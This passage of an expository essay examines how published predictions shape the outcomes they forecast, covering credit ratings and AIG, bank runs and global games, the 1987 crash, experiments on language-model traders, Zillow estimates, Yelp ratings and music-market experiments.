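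A loan contract's terms can also determine which equilibrium survives. If two agencies compete on accuracy and interest depends on the lower of their ratings, only the tough equilibrium survives, because either agency can force it by becoming stricter. If interest depends on the higher rating, only the soft one survives. In a sample of 50 loan contracts that Manso cites, 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and 8 an average.

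These results are theoretical, and the examples are not fitted to any real company. The assumption that ratings affect borrowing costs has better evidence. In 1982 Moody's divided its grades more finely, so that an A became an A1, A2 or A3. Kliger and Sarig, whose study Manso cites, found that bond yields then moved in the direction the new labels implied.

### AIG in September 2008

The insurer American International Group (AIG) had sold other firms protection against losses on debt, much of it linked to mortgages. The contracts entitled those firms to more collateral if AIG's rating fell. As ThinkAdvisor's *What AIG Said About Ratings In Its Last 10-Q* (2008) reports, AIG warned in August that rating cuts could lead to demands for more than $14 billion. In mid-September, Moody's cut AIG's rating from Aa3 to A2 and Standard & Poor's cut it from AA− to A−.

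According to ProPublica's timeline, AIG had posted $16.5 billion in collateral by early August, and the downgrade on 15 September forced it to find another $14.5 billion. The next day, the Federal Reserve pledged $85 billion to rescue it. Standard & Poor's had given AIG's "reduced flexibility in meeting additional collateral needs" as one reason for the downgrade, which then added to those needs. The US government's audit office also reports that the downgrades prompted the collateral calls (GAO, 2009).

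This is a clear case of a jump in the response to a rating, and AIG had published the approximate size of the jump a month earlier. The case is much weaker evidence for multiple equilibria, because AIG had already reported $26.2 billion in unrealised losses on these contracts and might have failed even if the agencies had left its rating unchanged. In addition, Manso's model covers higher interest payments, not a sudden demand for collateral.

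### When a rival changes its terms

Freddie Mac's tiers also changed the mix of loans offered to its competitor, Fannie Mae. According to an account that Bubb and Kaufman quote, Fannie Mae was soon "besieged" by loans that Freddie Mac had already rejected, and it quickly adopted the same thresholds.

*Game Dynamics in Multi-agent Performative Prediction* studies this kind of competition in a "Bank Game" between two lenders. Each lender sets a minimum credit score and an interest rate. Borrowers take the lowest rate for which they qualify and split evenly between the lenders if the rates are equal.

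Suppose there are 1,000 safe borrowers, 1% of whom will default, and 3,500 riskier ones, 8% of whom will. Bank A accepts everyone, and Bank B accepts only the safe group. If A's interest rate is slightly above B's, A gets only the riskier borrowers, and its default rate is 8%. If A's interest rate is slightly below B's, A gets all 4,500 borrowers, its default rate is 6.4%, and B has no customers. Both banks' data therefore jump when A cuts its rate from just above B's to just below it, however small the cut.

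Wang, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under The Exponential Weights Dynamic*, analyse a version with two possible scores and two possible rates. They argue that, under reasonable assumptions, only two of the four combinations are worth considering. A bank can be *open*, with a low minimum score and a high rate, or *selective*, with a high minimum score and a low rate. Let h(γ, τ₁, τ₂) be the total profit from lending at rate γ to everyone with a score between τ₁ and τ₂, where 1 is the top score. The subscripts L and H mark the low and high values of each setting. A bank's payoffs are then:

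- a = ½h(γ_H, τ_L, 1) if both banks are open
- b = h(γ_L, τ_H, 1) if it is selective and its rival is open
- c = h(γ_H, τ_L, τ_H) if it is open and its rival is selective
- d = ½h(γ_L, τ_H, 1) if both are selective

For the 4,500 borrowers above, let the high rate be 10%, the low rate 8% and each loan $1,000. The bank's profits, in thousands of dollars, are as follows.

| | Rival is open | Rival is selective |
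|---|---|---|
| Bank is open | a = 65.5 | c = 42.0 |
| Bank is selective | b = 69.2 | d = 34.6 |

Each bank does better by doing the opposite of its rival, so there are two stable outcomes in which the banks specialise, and a third in which each is open with probability two-thirds.

The banks learn by exponential weights, the same kind of update that Piliouras and Yu studied. After every round, each bank shifts its probability of being open towards the option that would have earned more against the rival's current probabilities. If p is the bank's probability of being open, q is the rival's and η is the step size, then

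ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + η[q(a − b) + (1 − q)(c − d)].

Suppose η is 0.2 and the two banks start with probabilities of 60% and 61% of being open. After five rounds the probabilities are 63% and 70%, and after fifteen they are 3% and over 99%. Because it started one point lower, the first bank ends up selective and earns $69,200 a round, while the other ends up open and earns $42,000.

Wang and colleagues prove that this rule converges to an equilibrium in every symmetric game with two players and two options, apart from degenerate cases. The outcome depends on the payoffs:

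- If one option is better whatever the rival does, both banks adopt it.
- If each bank prefers to be the opposite of its rival, they specialise, unless they start with identical probabilities. In that case they converge to the random mixture, provided that η is below 8/(|a − b| + |c − d|), which is 0.72 here.
- If each bank prefers to match its rival, the starting point determines the outcome. Some starting points again require η to be below that limit.

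The proof requires both banks to use the same step size, at least in the harder cases, and assumes that each bank knows what both options would have earned. *Game Dynamics in Multi-agent Performative Prediction* extends the convergence result to banks that estimate those earnings from enough customers. The paper calls the rule no-regret, meaning that a bank's average result approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight, but Wang and colleagues note that this is not strictly true with a constant step size.

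The paper's profit formula is also unusual. It counts 1 + γ as the gain from a repaid loan and 1 as the loss from a default, so it treats the returned principal as profit. At an interest rate of 8%, a bank using this formula would break even if 48% of borrowers repaid, whereas the true figure is about 93%. The table above uses conventional profits. With the paper's formula, both banks in this example would be open. The theorem holds for any payoffs, but which outcome it predicts for lenders depends on the formula.

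The restriction to two options matters more, because it removes the jump that makes the Bank Game interesting. If both banks were lending at 10%, either could almost double its profit by charging 9.99%, but that rate isn't available. The banks also choose at random between fixed offers, so a small change in one bank's probabilities changes the other's expected profit only slightly. More options could also bring back cycles. Wang and colleagues explain that the standard examples of oscillation come from games whose only equilibrium is a random mixture. A symmetric two-player game needs at least three options for this, as in rock-paper-scissors.

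## Bank runs, market crashes and herding

A wide spread of personal thresholds makes a population's response smooth when each person reacts only to the model. But depositors and traders also react to one another, so each person who switches gives others a reason to switch. The collective response can then be abrupt even when the differences between individuals are small and smooth.

### A crowd of 100 people

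Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. A person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join, and the riot would end with one rioter.

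If r(t) is the share of people rioting at time t, and F(x) is the share whose thresholds are at most x, then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)].

This has the same form as retraining a self-fulfilling forecast, so the crowd always has an equilibrium, where the curve of F meets the diagonal.

The missing threshold in the second crowd is artificial, but Granovetter found that the outcome can also jump when thresholds follow a smooth bell curve. With a mean threshold of 25, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about 6 as the standard deviation grows to 12.2, then jumps to nearly 100 just above that value. The low outcome disappears there, as it does at the tipping points of the logistic curve.

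A slight shift in everyone's threshold can have the same effect. With a standard deviation of 12, about 4 people riot. If every threshold then falls by one, everybody is rioting after 15 rounds, though fewer than a tenth have joined after the first nine. If people reacted to a fixed outside signal instead of to one another, the same shift would change at most three or four people's decisions. A published riot forecast that made everyone slightly bolder could therefore cause a jump in the data.

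Chance also affects whether a riot spreads. Granovetter considers crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99%. About half of these crowds produce one rioter or none, because they happen to have no one with a threshold of 0% or no one with a threshold of 1%. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes cascades less sensitive to such accidents. A likely reason is that someone who joins on impulse can fill a gap in the thresholds.

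### Two outcomes for one bank

Thomas Schelling developed a similar model at about the same time, and *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* lists bank runs among the uses he suggested. In 1983 Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed how depositors' thresholds can arise from the way a bank works. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) set out a simplified version in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*.

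Suppose a bank has $20 million in cash and $80 million in loans. It owes depositors $80 million, and the rest belongs to its owners. Depositors can withdraw at any time, but borrowers repay later. If depositors ask for more than $20 million, the bank runs out of cash and fails. The loans then lose a quarter of their value, because a receiver manages them less well or sells them in a hurry. If the bank survives, depositors who keep their accounts also get convenience worth 5 cents per dollar deposited.

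Suppose borrowers will repay 90 cents per dollar lent, or $72 million in total.

- **If everyone waits**, the bank ends up with $92 million and can pay its depositors in full. Anyone who withdrew early would only lose the convenience.
- **If everyone runs**, the first in line take the $20 million in cash. The bank fails, its loans fetch $54 million, and the remaining depositors get 90 cents per dollar. A depositor who waits gets 90 cents for certain, whereas one who runs has a one-in-four chance of getting the full dollar.

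Each depositor does best by doing what the others do, whether that is waiting or running. In Granovetter's terms, every depositor has the same threshold for running, 25% of deposits withdrawn.

Both outcomes are possible whenever borrowers will repay at least 75 cents but less than $1 per dollar lent, so the bank's finances alone do not determine whether it survives. Below 75 cents, the bank can't pay its depositors even without a run. At $1 or more, even a failed bank would repay everyone, so nobody gains by running.

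### How noisy information selects one outcome

The two outcomes depend on every depositor knowing exactly how strong the bank is, and knowing that the others know it too. In a *global game*, each person instead has slightly different private information. Grafenhofer and Kuhle (2021), in *Observing Actions in Global Games*, summarise a version by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin in which people decide whether to attack a target such as a bank or a currency.

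Let S be the target's strength, the share of people who must attack to bring it down. Attacking costs c and pays 1 if the attack succeeds. If everyone knew S and it lay between 0 and 1, everyone attacking and no one attacking would both be equilibria. Instead, each person sees S plus a small, normally distributed error, and attacks if the result is below some cutoff. Let S* be the strength at which an attack only just succeeds.

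1. Someone who sees exactly the cutoff value is indifferent, so that person must believe that the attack will succeed with probability c.
2. Errors are symmetric. When the true strength is S*, a share 1 − c of people therefore see a value below the cutoff and attack.
3. At S*, the share attacking equals the target's strength, so S* = 1 − c.

Each strength now has only one outcome, however small the errors are, but a sharp threshold remains. With c = 0.3, attacks succeed below a strength of 0.7 and fail above it. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.01, 99% of people attack at a strength of 0.68 and fewer than 1% attack at 0.73. The number of attackers falls steeply but continuously as strength rises, while the outcome switches abruptly from success to failure at 0.7.

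Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner applied this approach to banks in 2005. Similar reasoning gives a threshold for the example bank when depositors' errors are tiny. A depositor at the cutoff doesn't know whether the others are more or less pessimistic, so they treat every share of withdrawals from 0% to 100% as equally likely.

There is a one-in-four chance that withdrawals stay within the bank's cash. Waiting is then worth 5 cents more than running, an average gain of 1.25 cents. Otherwise the bank fails, and running gives a chance of a full dollar instead of v, the amount borrowers repay per dollar lent. (In this example, depositors left in the failed bank also get v per dollar.) If a share n of depositors runs, that chance is 0.25/n, and the average gain from running is

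0.25 × ln 4 × (1 − v), or about 0.35(1 − v).

The two gains are equal at v = 0.964. Nobody runs at 97 cents, but at 96 cents everybody does, and the bank fails even though it could have repaid all its depositors with almost $17 million to spare. Private information has therefore removed the second outcome but not the jump, which now occurs at a level of loan losses that a forecaster could in principle calculate.

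### A published forecast as a public signal

A published risk forecast partly restores common knowledge, because every depositor sees it and knows that the others have seen it. As Grafenhofer and Kuhle report, George-Marios Angeletos and Iván Werning found that public signals help people coordinate on more than one outcome.

Suppose everyone sees a public forecast y of the bank's strength, with an error of standard deviation τ, as well as a private estimate with an error of standard deviation σ. When c = ½, the calculation above becomes

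(S* − y)/τ² = Φ⁻¹(S*)/σ,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. This equation has a single solution for every forecast only if σ is at most about 2.5τ². The table shows the strength below which the bank fails when τ = 0.1.

| Typical private error, σ | Fails below, after a forecast of 0.5 | Fails below, after a forecast of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
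| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 0.03 | 0.14 or 0.86 | 0.95 |

With private errors of 0.02, a bank whose true strength is 0.6 survives a forecast of 0.5 but fails after a forecast of 0.4. The lower forecast is wrong about the bank's strength but still causes it to fail, partly because each depositor expects the others to act on the forecast. With private errors of 0.03, the bank can either survive or fail after a forecast of 0.5.

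A more accurate public forecast can make this worse. When depositors' private estimates have a typical error of 0.02, a public forecast with a typical error of 0.10 always leaves one outcome, but one with a typical error of 0.08 allows two. With the more accurate forecast, depositors put more weight on the information they share and less on what only they know.

Grafenhofer and Kuhle show that several outcomes can also return without any public forecast if people can see one another's actions, for example by watching the queue outside a branch. In their simplest model, each person privately observes, with some error, the size of the attack minus the target's strength. The attack's size runs from 0 to 1, and multiple outcomes are possible once the error's standard deviation is below about 0.4, so even quite imprecise observations are enough. The single outcome in the Morris–Shin model is therefore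 fragile when people watch one another closely.

### One model, two datasets

If a forecast of 0.5 can lead to either calm or a run, a distribution map cannot represent both outcomes. Averaging them would describe a bank that loses half its deposits, which matches neither outcome. A global game gives a rule for choosing one. The alternative is to use the stateful version of the theory, which also allows for hysteresis.

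Koh, Li and Uzui (2025), in *Inertial Coordination Games*, show when the past matters in the long run. In their model, the payoff from a risky action depends on a fixed fundamental and on how many people took the action in the previous round. Meanwhile, people privately learn about the fundamental. The result depends on how fast the precision of their beliefs, defined as one divided by the variance, grows with time t:

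- **More slowly than t².** The effect of an initial shock dies out, and only the fundamental determines the final outcome. This happens if people receive one equally informative signal per round, since precision then grows in proportion to t.
- **Faster than t².** An initial shock can become self-fulfilling. This can happen if people meet at random and share everything they have learned.

When learning is slow, a map without memory can describe where the population ends up, but not how it gets there. Two banks with the same finances and published score can produce different data when learning is fast, because one of them had a scare. Koh and colleagues also show that if learning is slow and each person's information is precise, a long quiet period can be followed by a sudden switch, so a spike in withdrawals alone does not show that two outcomes were possible.

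### American bank runs from 1863 to 1934

Correia and colleagues tested the theories on a period that had many runs and no federal deposit insurance until its end. They used language models to search historical newspapers and found 3,984 runs on individual US banks. More than half of the runs (2,074) did not end in the bank's failure.

For nationally chartered banks, they matched the runs to balance sheets and estimated how well a bank's condition predicted trouble within a year. The table shows the AUC, the probability that predicted risk was higher for a randomly chosen bank that went on to have the event than for a randomly chosen bank that didn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

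| Event within one year | Balance sheet only | Balance sheet plus local and national conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Any run | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Run without failure | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Run with failure | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Any failure | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Balance sheets predicted failures much better than runs. A bank's condition also strongly affected whether it survived a run. Among the weakest tenth of banks, 59% of those that suffered a run failed, whereas the strongest tenth seldom did. (The researchers fitted and scored these models on the same data, so the figures somewhat overstate how well the models would have forecast new events.)

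The closest matches to Merton's imaginary run on a solvent bank are 53 runs that newspapers blamed on misinformation or confusion. Only 11% ended in failure, and the banks that failed turned out to be weak or fraudulent. With so few cases, the underlying failure rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 23%, but even 23% is far below the rate for the weakest banks.

In the simple models of Diamond and Dybvig and of Goldstein and Pauzner, every run ends in failure, so they don't explain why many banks survived runs. Some survivors borrowed from other banks or received new money from their owners. Among runs that did not end in failure, 28% involved a temporary closure, often with an examination to prove that the bank was solvent. Suppose closing for an examination would cost the example bank 5% of the value of its loans, while failure would cost it 25%. A run could then destroy the bank only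 if its loans were worth between 75 and 79 cents per dollar, instead of between 75 cents and $1.

Correia and colleagues conclude that their findings "temper the view" that small shocks cause large jumps to bad outcomes through self-fulfilling runs. The evidence is strong for bank failures but weaker for withdrawals, which may still have jumped at banks that survived. A bank's chance of a run was about 3.5 percentage points higher in the year after a run on another bank in the same city, compared with an average of 0.4%. This could reflect contagion or local economic trouble that weakened both banks.

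No published risk model caused these runs, and the researchers made their predictions about a century too late to influence them. Depositors' own expectations did cause some runs, most clearly the 53 that began with false information.

### Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank held about $173 billion in deposits at the end of 2022, and more than 90% of it exceeded the federal insurance limit. On 8 March 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew about $42 billion the next day and tried to withdraw about $100 billion more on 10 March, when regulators closed the bank.

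The speed suggests that depositors were watching one another, but the bank was also in serious trouble because higher interest rates had cut the market value of its long-term bonds. Correia and colleagues cite three studies which found that the banks most exposed to interest-rate risk suffered most in that month's turmoil. This pattern is more consistent with a run that starts when a bank's condition falls below a threshold than with a panic that could have struck any bank.

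A prediction helped to set off the run. The rating agency Moody's had warned the bank that a downgrade was likely, and the bank sold the bonds and sought capital partly to limit the downgrade. The announcement of these steps alarmed depositors. The bank did not face contractual triggers like those that turned AIG's downgrade into immediate demands for collateral. The losses on the bonds had prompted Moody's warning, and they would have given depositors a reason to leave even without it.

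### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by 22.6%. Many institutions were using portfolio insurance, a strategy that automatically sells shares as prices fall to keep a portfolio above a chosen floor. One simple version holds shares worth three times the amount by which the portfolio exceeds the floor. An investor with a portfolio of $100 and a floor of $80 would hold $60 of shares. If prices fall by 10%, the shares are worth $54 and the portfolio $94. The target for shares is now $42, so the investor must sell $12 worth.

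These sales push prices down further, which leads to more sales. If each 1% fall triggers sales that cause a further fall of g%, an initial fall of d% becomes d/(1 − g)%. Bad news that lowered prices by 11.3% would have been enough to produce the whole crash if g were 0.5, compared with 18% if g were 0.2. In this simple version, the market's response is continuous as long as g is below 1.

The dispute is essentially about the size of g. The Brady Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate the crash, concluded that portfolio insurance played a large role. It found that insurers had sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares that day, around 40% of futures sales by traders other than market makers. They also sold about $2 billion of shares directly. Together, these sales were only about 0.2% of the value of US shares.

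The economist Richard Roll pointed out that 19 of 23 national stock markets fell by more than 20% in October 1987, although most had little or no portfolio insurance. Portfolio insurance is therefore unlikely to have been the sole cause of the crash, but it could still have deepened the fall in the United States.

Gérard Gennotte and Hayne Leland, one of the strategy's inventors, showed in 1990 how fairly small automatic sales could still cause a jump. In their model, other investors can't tell that the sales are automatic and mistake them for a sign of bad news, so they hold back from buying, and the price can suddenly drop much lower. If everyone knows that the sales are automatic, the effect is far smaller.

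*Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (Jackson and Pernoud, 2020) distinguishes contagion, in which a change in fundamentals spreads through the system, from a shift between self-fulfilling outcomes. It counts fire sales as contagion, because forced selling lowers the value of other institutions' assets. Simple portfolio insurance works the same way, while the sudden drop in Gennotte and Leland's model is a shift between outcomes. Data from a single day aren't enough to determine which of these happened.

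Users of portfolio insurance calculated their trades as though those trades would not affect the market, a weakness the strategy shares with retraining. But portfolio insurance did not forecast prices, so no prediction caused the selling.

### Do AI traders herd?

In February 2025 Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned that generative AI could lead to herding and greater volatility (Treasury & Risk, *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets*, 2025). Experiments since then have reached apparently opposite conclusions, largely because they measure different things.

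Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, define herding as ignoring one's own information to follow the market. They repeated a laboratory study of 32 financial professionals, using four language models in place of people. Each participant received a private clue about an asset's value, saw the earlier trades and decided whether to buy, sell or do nothing.

| | Language models | Professionals |
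|---|---|---|
| Decisions that followed private information | 61–97% | 46–51% |
| Decisions in a cascade, ignoring private information because of earlier trades | 0–9% | About 20% |

When the models did ignore their own clue, they usually traded against the trend, which was not always sensible because other people's trades can contain useful information. Hansen and Lee then gave the models extra guidance on maximising profit, as a bank probably would, and the models joined cascades when it was profitable, though still not readily. In another variation, where red stood for good news and green for bad, the models made very few rational decisions.

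*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports a similar contrast in simulated markets that usually produce bubbles when people trade. Most language models kept prices near the asset's fundamental value, and their final portfolios were more alike than people's.

This similarity could be a problem even if no model copies another. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between price and value, and measured how closely the remainders agreed. If N traders' remainders each have variance σ² and an average correlation of κ, the variance of their average is

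(1 − κ)σ²/N + κσ².

Adding traders shrinks the first term but not the second. In the experiment, the variance for one model was 0.021, and adding more models could not have reduced it below 0.010. Pairs of more capable models agreed more closely, whether or not they came from the same company.

Ross and colleagues then simulated markets with different proportions of AI traders, while the rest traded at random. When the AI traders had accurate information, replacing random traders with them brought prices closer to the true value. The researchers next showed every AI trader commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. Pricing errors now grew with the proportion of AI traders, reaching five to seven times the baseline when all traders were AI. The false prediction clearly caused this response, because the researchers inserted it. But the commentary also told the models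 to trade on the lower estimate, so the result partly measures how readily they follow instructions. The researchers tested only six proportions of AI traders, too few to tell a jump from a steep rise.

Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, predict a true jump. They study the Minority Game, in which players repeatedly choose one of two sides and those on the less crowded side win. Suppose weaker models choose side A 60% of the time, and stronger models notice this and choose B 80% of the time. If f is the share of stronger models, the average lean towards A is

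0.2(1 − f) − 0.6f,

which is zero at f = 0.25. In a very large population, the stronger models have a big advantage when they make up less than a quarter of players. Above a quarter, they crowd onto B and suffer an equally big disadvantage. Each one's prediction of the crowd is right on its own but wrong when too many others share it.

A pilot with 11 players, using Gemini 3.1 Pro and the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, partly matched the theory. A single strong model had a small, noisy advantage, which disappeared when strong models made up 18% or 27% of players and reversed at 55%. The theory predicts a gradual change with so few players, so the pilot can't confirm the jump. It is also unclear whether predictions caused the reversal, because Chong and colleagues got the same pattern in a control where the stronger players all followed a rule that ignored the crowd. This suggests that acting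 alike was enough to cause it.

The experiments are therefore compatible. Language models may be less likely than people to copy the trades they see, yet still trade alike because they interpret the same information in the same way. Hansen and Lee's models are also old now, and the findings of Ross and colleagues suggest that newer ones would agree more. The effect on real markets is unknown. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, found no study that applied standard measures of herding to live trading by AI.

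### Feedback from home-price estimates

The property website Zillow publishes estimates of the market value of 104 million US homes. It updates them using recent list and sale prices, and sellers and buyers look at them when they set prices. Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, measured this loop with data from Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh. Zillow changed its algorithm three times in 2019, which moved many estimates although the homes had not changed. The researchers used these changes to separate the effect of an estimate from the effect of a home's quality.

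When the estimate rose by 1%, the list price rose by 0.733%. For a given list price, a 1% higher estimate also raised the sale price by 0.081%, with a standard error of 0.039. Here the prediction caused part of the response.

Because each effect is below 1, errors shrink as they pass around the loop. Fu and colleagues simulated 10,000 similar homes and raised the homes' price estimates by 20% on average. Prices returned to normal after about 60 weekly rounds. In their data, sale prices followed list prices almost one for one, but the simulation leaves this out. Including it would strengthen the combined effect, so that a 1% higher estimate would raise the sale price by roughly 0.7–0.8%, which is still less than 1%.

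The start of the Covid-19 pandemic provided a further test. In March 2020, prices rose unexpectedly in some zip codes and fell in others. If the feedback preserved such disturbances, the gap between these areas should have lasted or widened, but it disappeared within a few months.

Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, agree that an error in one home's estimate fades, but they warn that people's reliance on the estimates can grow. They estimate that a $10,000 higher estimate raises the sale price by about $1,500, a reliance of 15%. The sale price therefore ends up 15% closer to the estimate than it would otherwise have been, so a 10% error looks like 8.5%. If Zillow then reports greater accuracy, people may rely on the estimates more, and at a reliance of 50% the same error would look like 5%. In their model, this can continue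 until people rely on the estimates completely, the estimates appear perfect, and prices bear no relation to what buyers value.

The evidence for this spiral is only suggestive. After Zillow's major update in June 2021, its average error fell from 4.4% to 3.4%, but the range it displayed around each estimate widened from 22.7% to 24.7%. Malik and Manzoor think the earlier ranges may have been too narrow, but acknowledge that this does not confirm their model. Fu and colleagues' reassuring result depends on how much people relied on the estimates in 2019. If that reliance grew towards 100%, the feedback would approach 1 and errors would take much longer to fade.

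## Rankings, ratings and recommendations

Zillow shows its estimate as a number, so an estimate that is 1% higher looks 1% higher to readers. A recommender system, which picks what to show each person from a large catalogue, sorts items by score and usually shows people only the order. A video that scores 0.501 ranks first ahead of one that scores 0.500, just as it would ahead of one that scores 0.1. If the score of 0.500 rises by 0.002, those two videos swap places.

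Rounding has a similar effect on ratings. A site that shows half-stars displays an average of 3.74 as 3.5 stars and an average of 3.76 as 4. Limited space also creates a cutoff. If a phone screen has room for five videos, the sixth gets few views, however close its score is to the fifth's.

Whether the distribution map jumps too depends on how many people see the same list. When two songs swap places on a chart that everybody sees, the change affects everybody's attention at once. On personalised lists, a small change to the model swaps the top two items only for users whose top two scores were nearly tied. Suppose the gap between those scores is spread evenly from 0 to 0.2 across users, and an item's click rate falls by 20 percentage points when it drops to second place. An update that lowers every top item's score by 0.01 then causes a swap for 5% of users and lowers those items' average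 click rate by 1 percentage point. This response is continuous but not weak, because the average click rate falls by as much as the scores did.

### Two songs swap first place

Suppose a music site lists two songs. Of the visitors who notice song A, 50% click on it, and of those who notice song B, 51% do. But 80% of visitors notice the song in first place, and only 40% notice the one in second. The site retrains its model by setting each song's score to its latest click rate.

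| | A starts slightly ahead | B starts slightly ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A's click rate | 0.8 × 50% = 40% | 0.4 × 50% = 20% |
| B's click rate | 0.4 × 51% = 20.4% | 0.8 × 51% = 40.8% |
| What the next model learns | A is about twice as good | B is about twice as good |

Even if the first model separates the songs by only 0.01, the second separates them by about 0.2, and every later model keeps the same order. Both orders are therefore performatively stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data that a stable model produces never contradict it. Here, retraining would correct a wrong order only if the second-place song were more than twice as appealing as the first.

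The site can avoid the problem by dividing each click rate by the chance that visitors notice that place. With A on top, this gives 40/0.8 = 50% for A and 20.4/0.4 = 51% for B, so B moves up and stays there. Visitors' clicks still jump when the songs swap, but the scores the model learns no longer depend on the order. The site has to know how often visitors notice each place, which it can find out by occasionally showing the songs in random order. With A on top, it would also need about 56,000 visits for the one-point difference to reach twice its standard error.

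### Half-stars on Yelp

The review site Yelp rounds each restaurant's average rating to the nearest half-star. Anderson and Magruder (2012), in *Learning from the Crowd*, used this rounding to separate the effect of the stars from the effect of the food. Restaurants with averages of 3.74 and 3.76 are almost equally good, but one shows half a star more. The researchers combined 148,000 reviews of 328 restaurants in the San Francisco area with data on whether a table for four was still available on Thursday, Friday and Saturday evenings.

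An extra half-star on Yelp made restaurants sell out 19 percentage points more often, an increase of 49%. *Economists find Yelp significant to restaurants* (Yang, 2012) reports that going from 3 to 3.5 stars raised the chance of selling out at peak times from 13% to 34%. The average effect of a half-star was 27 points for restaurants that did not appear in guidebooks or newspaper rankings, and was not statistically significant for those that did. PhocusWire's *The power of reviews* reports that availability followed the displayed stars much more than the underlying average.

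Sell-out figures exaggerate the change in demand, because a few extra customers can fill a restaurant that was nearly full. The booking data also leave out walk-in customers. PhocusWire puts the increase in customers at a typical restaurant at 6–8%. *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue*, which used the same rounding points, found that a whole extra star raised revenue by 5–9%, and only at independent restaurants. So demand does jump at the rounding points, but by much less than the sell-out figures suggest.

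Restaurants just below a rounding point have a reason to post fake reviews. If many did so, the standard model of strategic classification would predict a cluster of restaurants just above it. Anderson and Magruder's checks found no sign of this manipulation at the rounding points. A restaurant with 450 reviews, about the sample average, and an average rating of 3.74 could reach 3.75 with four fake five-star reviews. Anderson's suggestion that fake reviews would have to outnumber a great many real ones therefore doesn't hold near a rounding point. His other suggestion, that customers who come because of a fake review and leave disappointed may post bad reviews, is more convincing. The checks also can't rule out fake reviews that restaurants post regardless of how close they are to a rounding point.

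Disappointment could make an honest rating unstable too. Suppose new reviewers give a restaurant 3.8 on average when it displays 3.5 stars, but only 3.7 when it displays 4 stars, because they expect more. Reviews then pull the average up when it is below 3.75 and down when it is above. The average settles near 3.75 while the displayed stars keep changing, so neither display is stable. This case is hypothetical because the booking results measure only how stars affect customer numbers, not how those customers then rate the restaurant. Low ratings can also remove a restaurant from the data by making it more likely to close, as Anenberg, Kuang and Kung (2022) found in *Social learning and local consumption amenities*.

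### Eight histories of one music market

Nobody can rerun the release of a hit song to see whether it would succeed again, so Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, ran several copies of the same small market instead. They built a website where 14,341 people, mostly young Americans, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

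A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the rest at random among eight "worlds", where people could also see how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a random order. In the second, the site sorted each world's songs by downloads, from most to least.

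The table shows the results for the eight worlds. Some of the figures come from *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009). The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 if every song gets the same number of downloads and close to 1 if one song gets them all.

| | Download counts, random order | Download counts, sorted |
|---|---|---|
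| Chance that a participant listened to the most popular song | About 20% | Almost 50% |
| Chance for a song of middling popularity | About 7% | About 5% |
| Gini coefficient in the eight worlds | 0.28–0.42 | 0.45–0.56 |

Every world in the second experiment was more unequal than the most unequal world in the first. The Gini coefficient was only 0.19 among people in the second experiment who saw no counts.

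Seeing the counts also made success harder to predict. Salganik and colleagues measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds. In both experiments, it was higher in the eight worlds than among people who chose independently. It was about 50% higher in the second experiment than in the first, although this difference narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p ≈ 0.06). The best songs, judged by the choices of people who saw no counts, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

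The worlds had the same songs and similar participants, so much of the difference between them must have come from chance events that later visitors amplified. Position probably mattered so much because people sampled few songs. At least half listened to no more than one. A third experiment repeated the second with 2,930 mostly older people, who listened to about twice as many songs each. Success seemed more predictable there, and Salganik and Watts suspect that the extra listening helped people notice good songs. But this experiment had only two worlds with download counts, so the estimate comes from a single comparison.

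### When early luck lasts

A simple model shows why sorting can preserve early luck. Suppose two songs compete. Half of all listeners choose on merit and pick the better song 70% of the time, while the other half copy others. Let x be the better song's share of past downloads.

- **Copiers follow the counts.** If they pick each song in proportion to its past downloads, the next listener picks the better song with probability 0.35 + 0.5x. This line meets the diagonal only at x = 0.7, so the better song ends up with 70% of downloads however badly it started.
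- **Copiers take the top song.** The probability is now 0.35 while the better song is behind and 0.85 while it is ahead. Both shares are stable, and early luck decides which one the market reaches.

Even with sorting, the worse song can stay ahead only if more than about 29% of listeners copy. Otherwise, enough listeners choose on merit to put the better song back on top. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes this kind of recovery, in which many people follow the crowd but enough others resist to help the better option recover, and each gain encourages more people to choose it.

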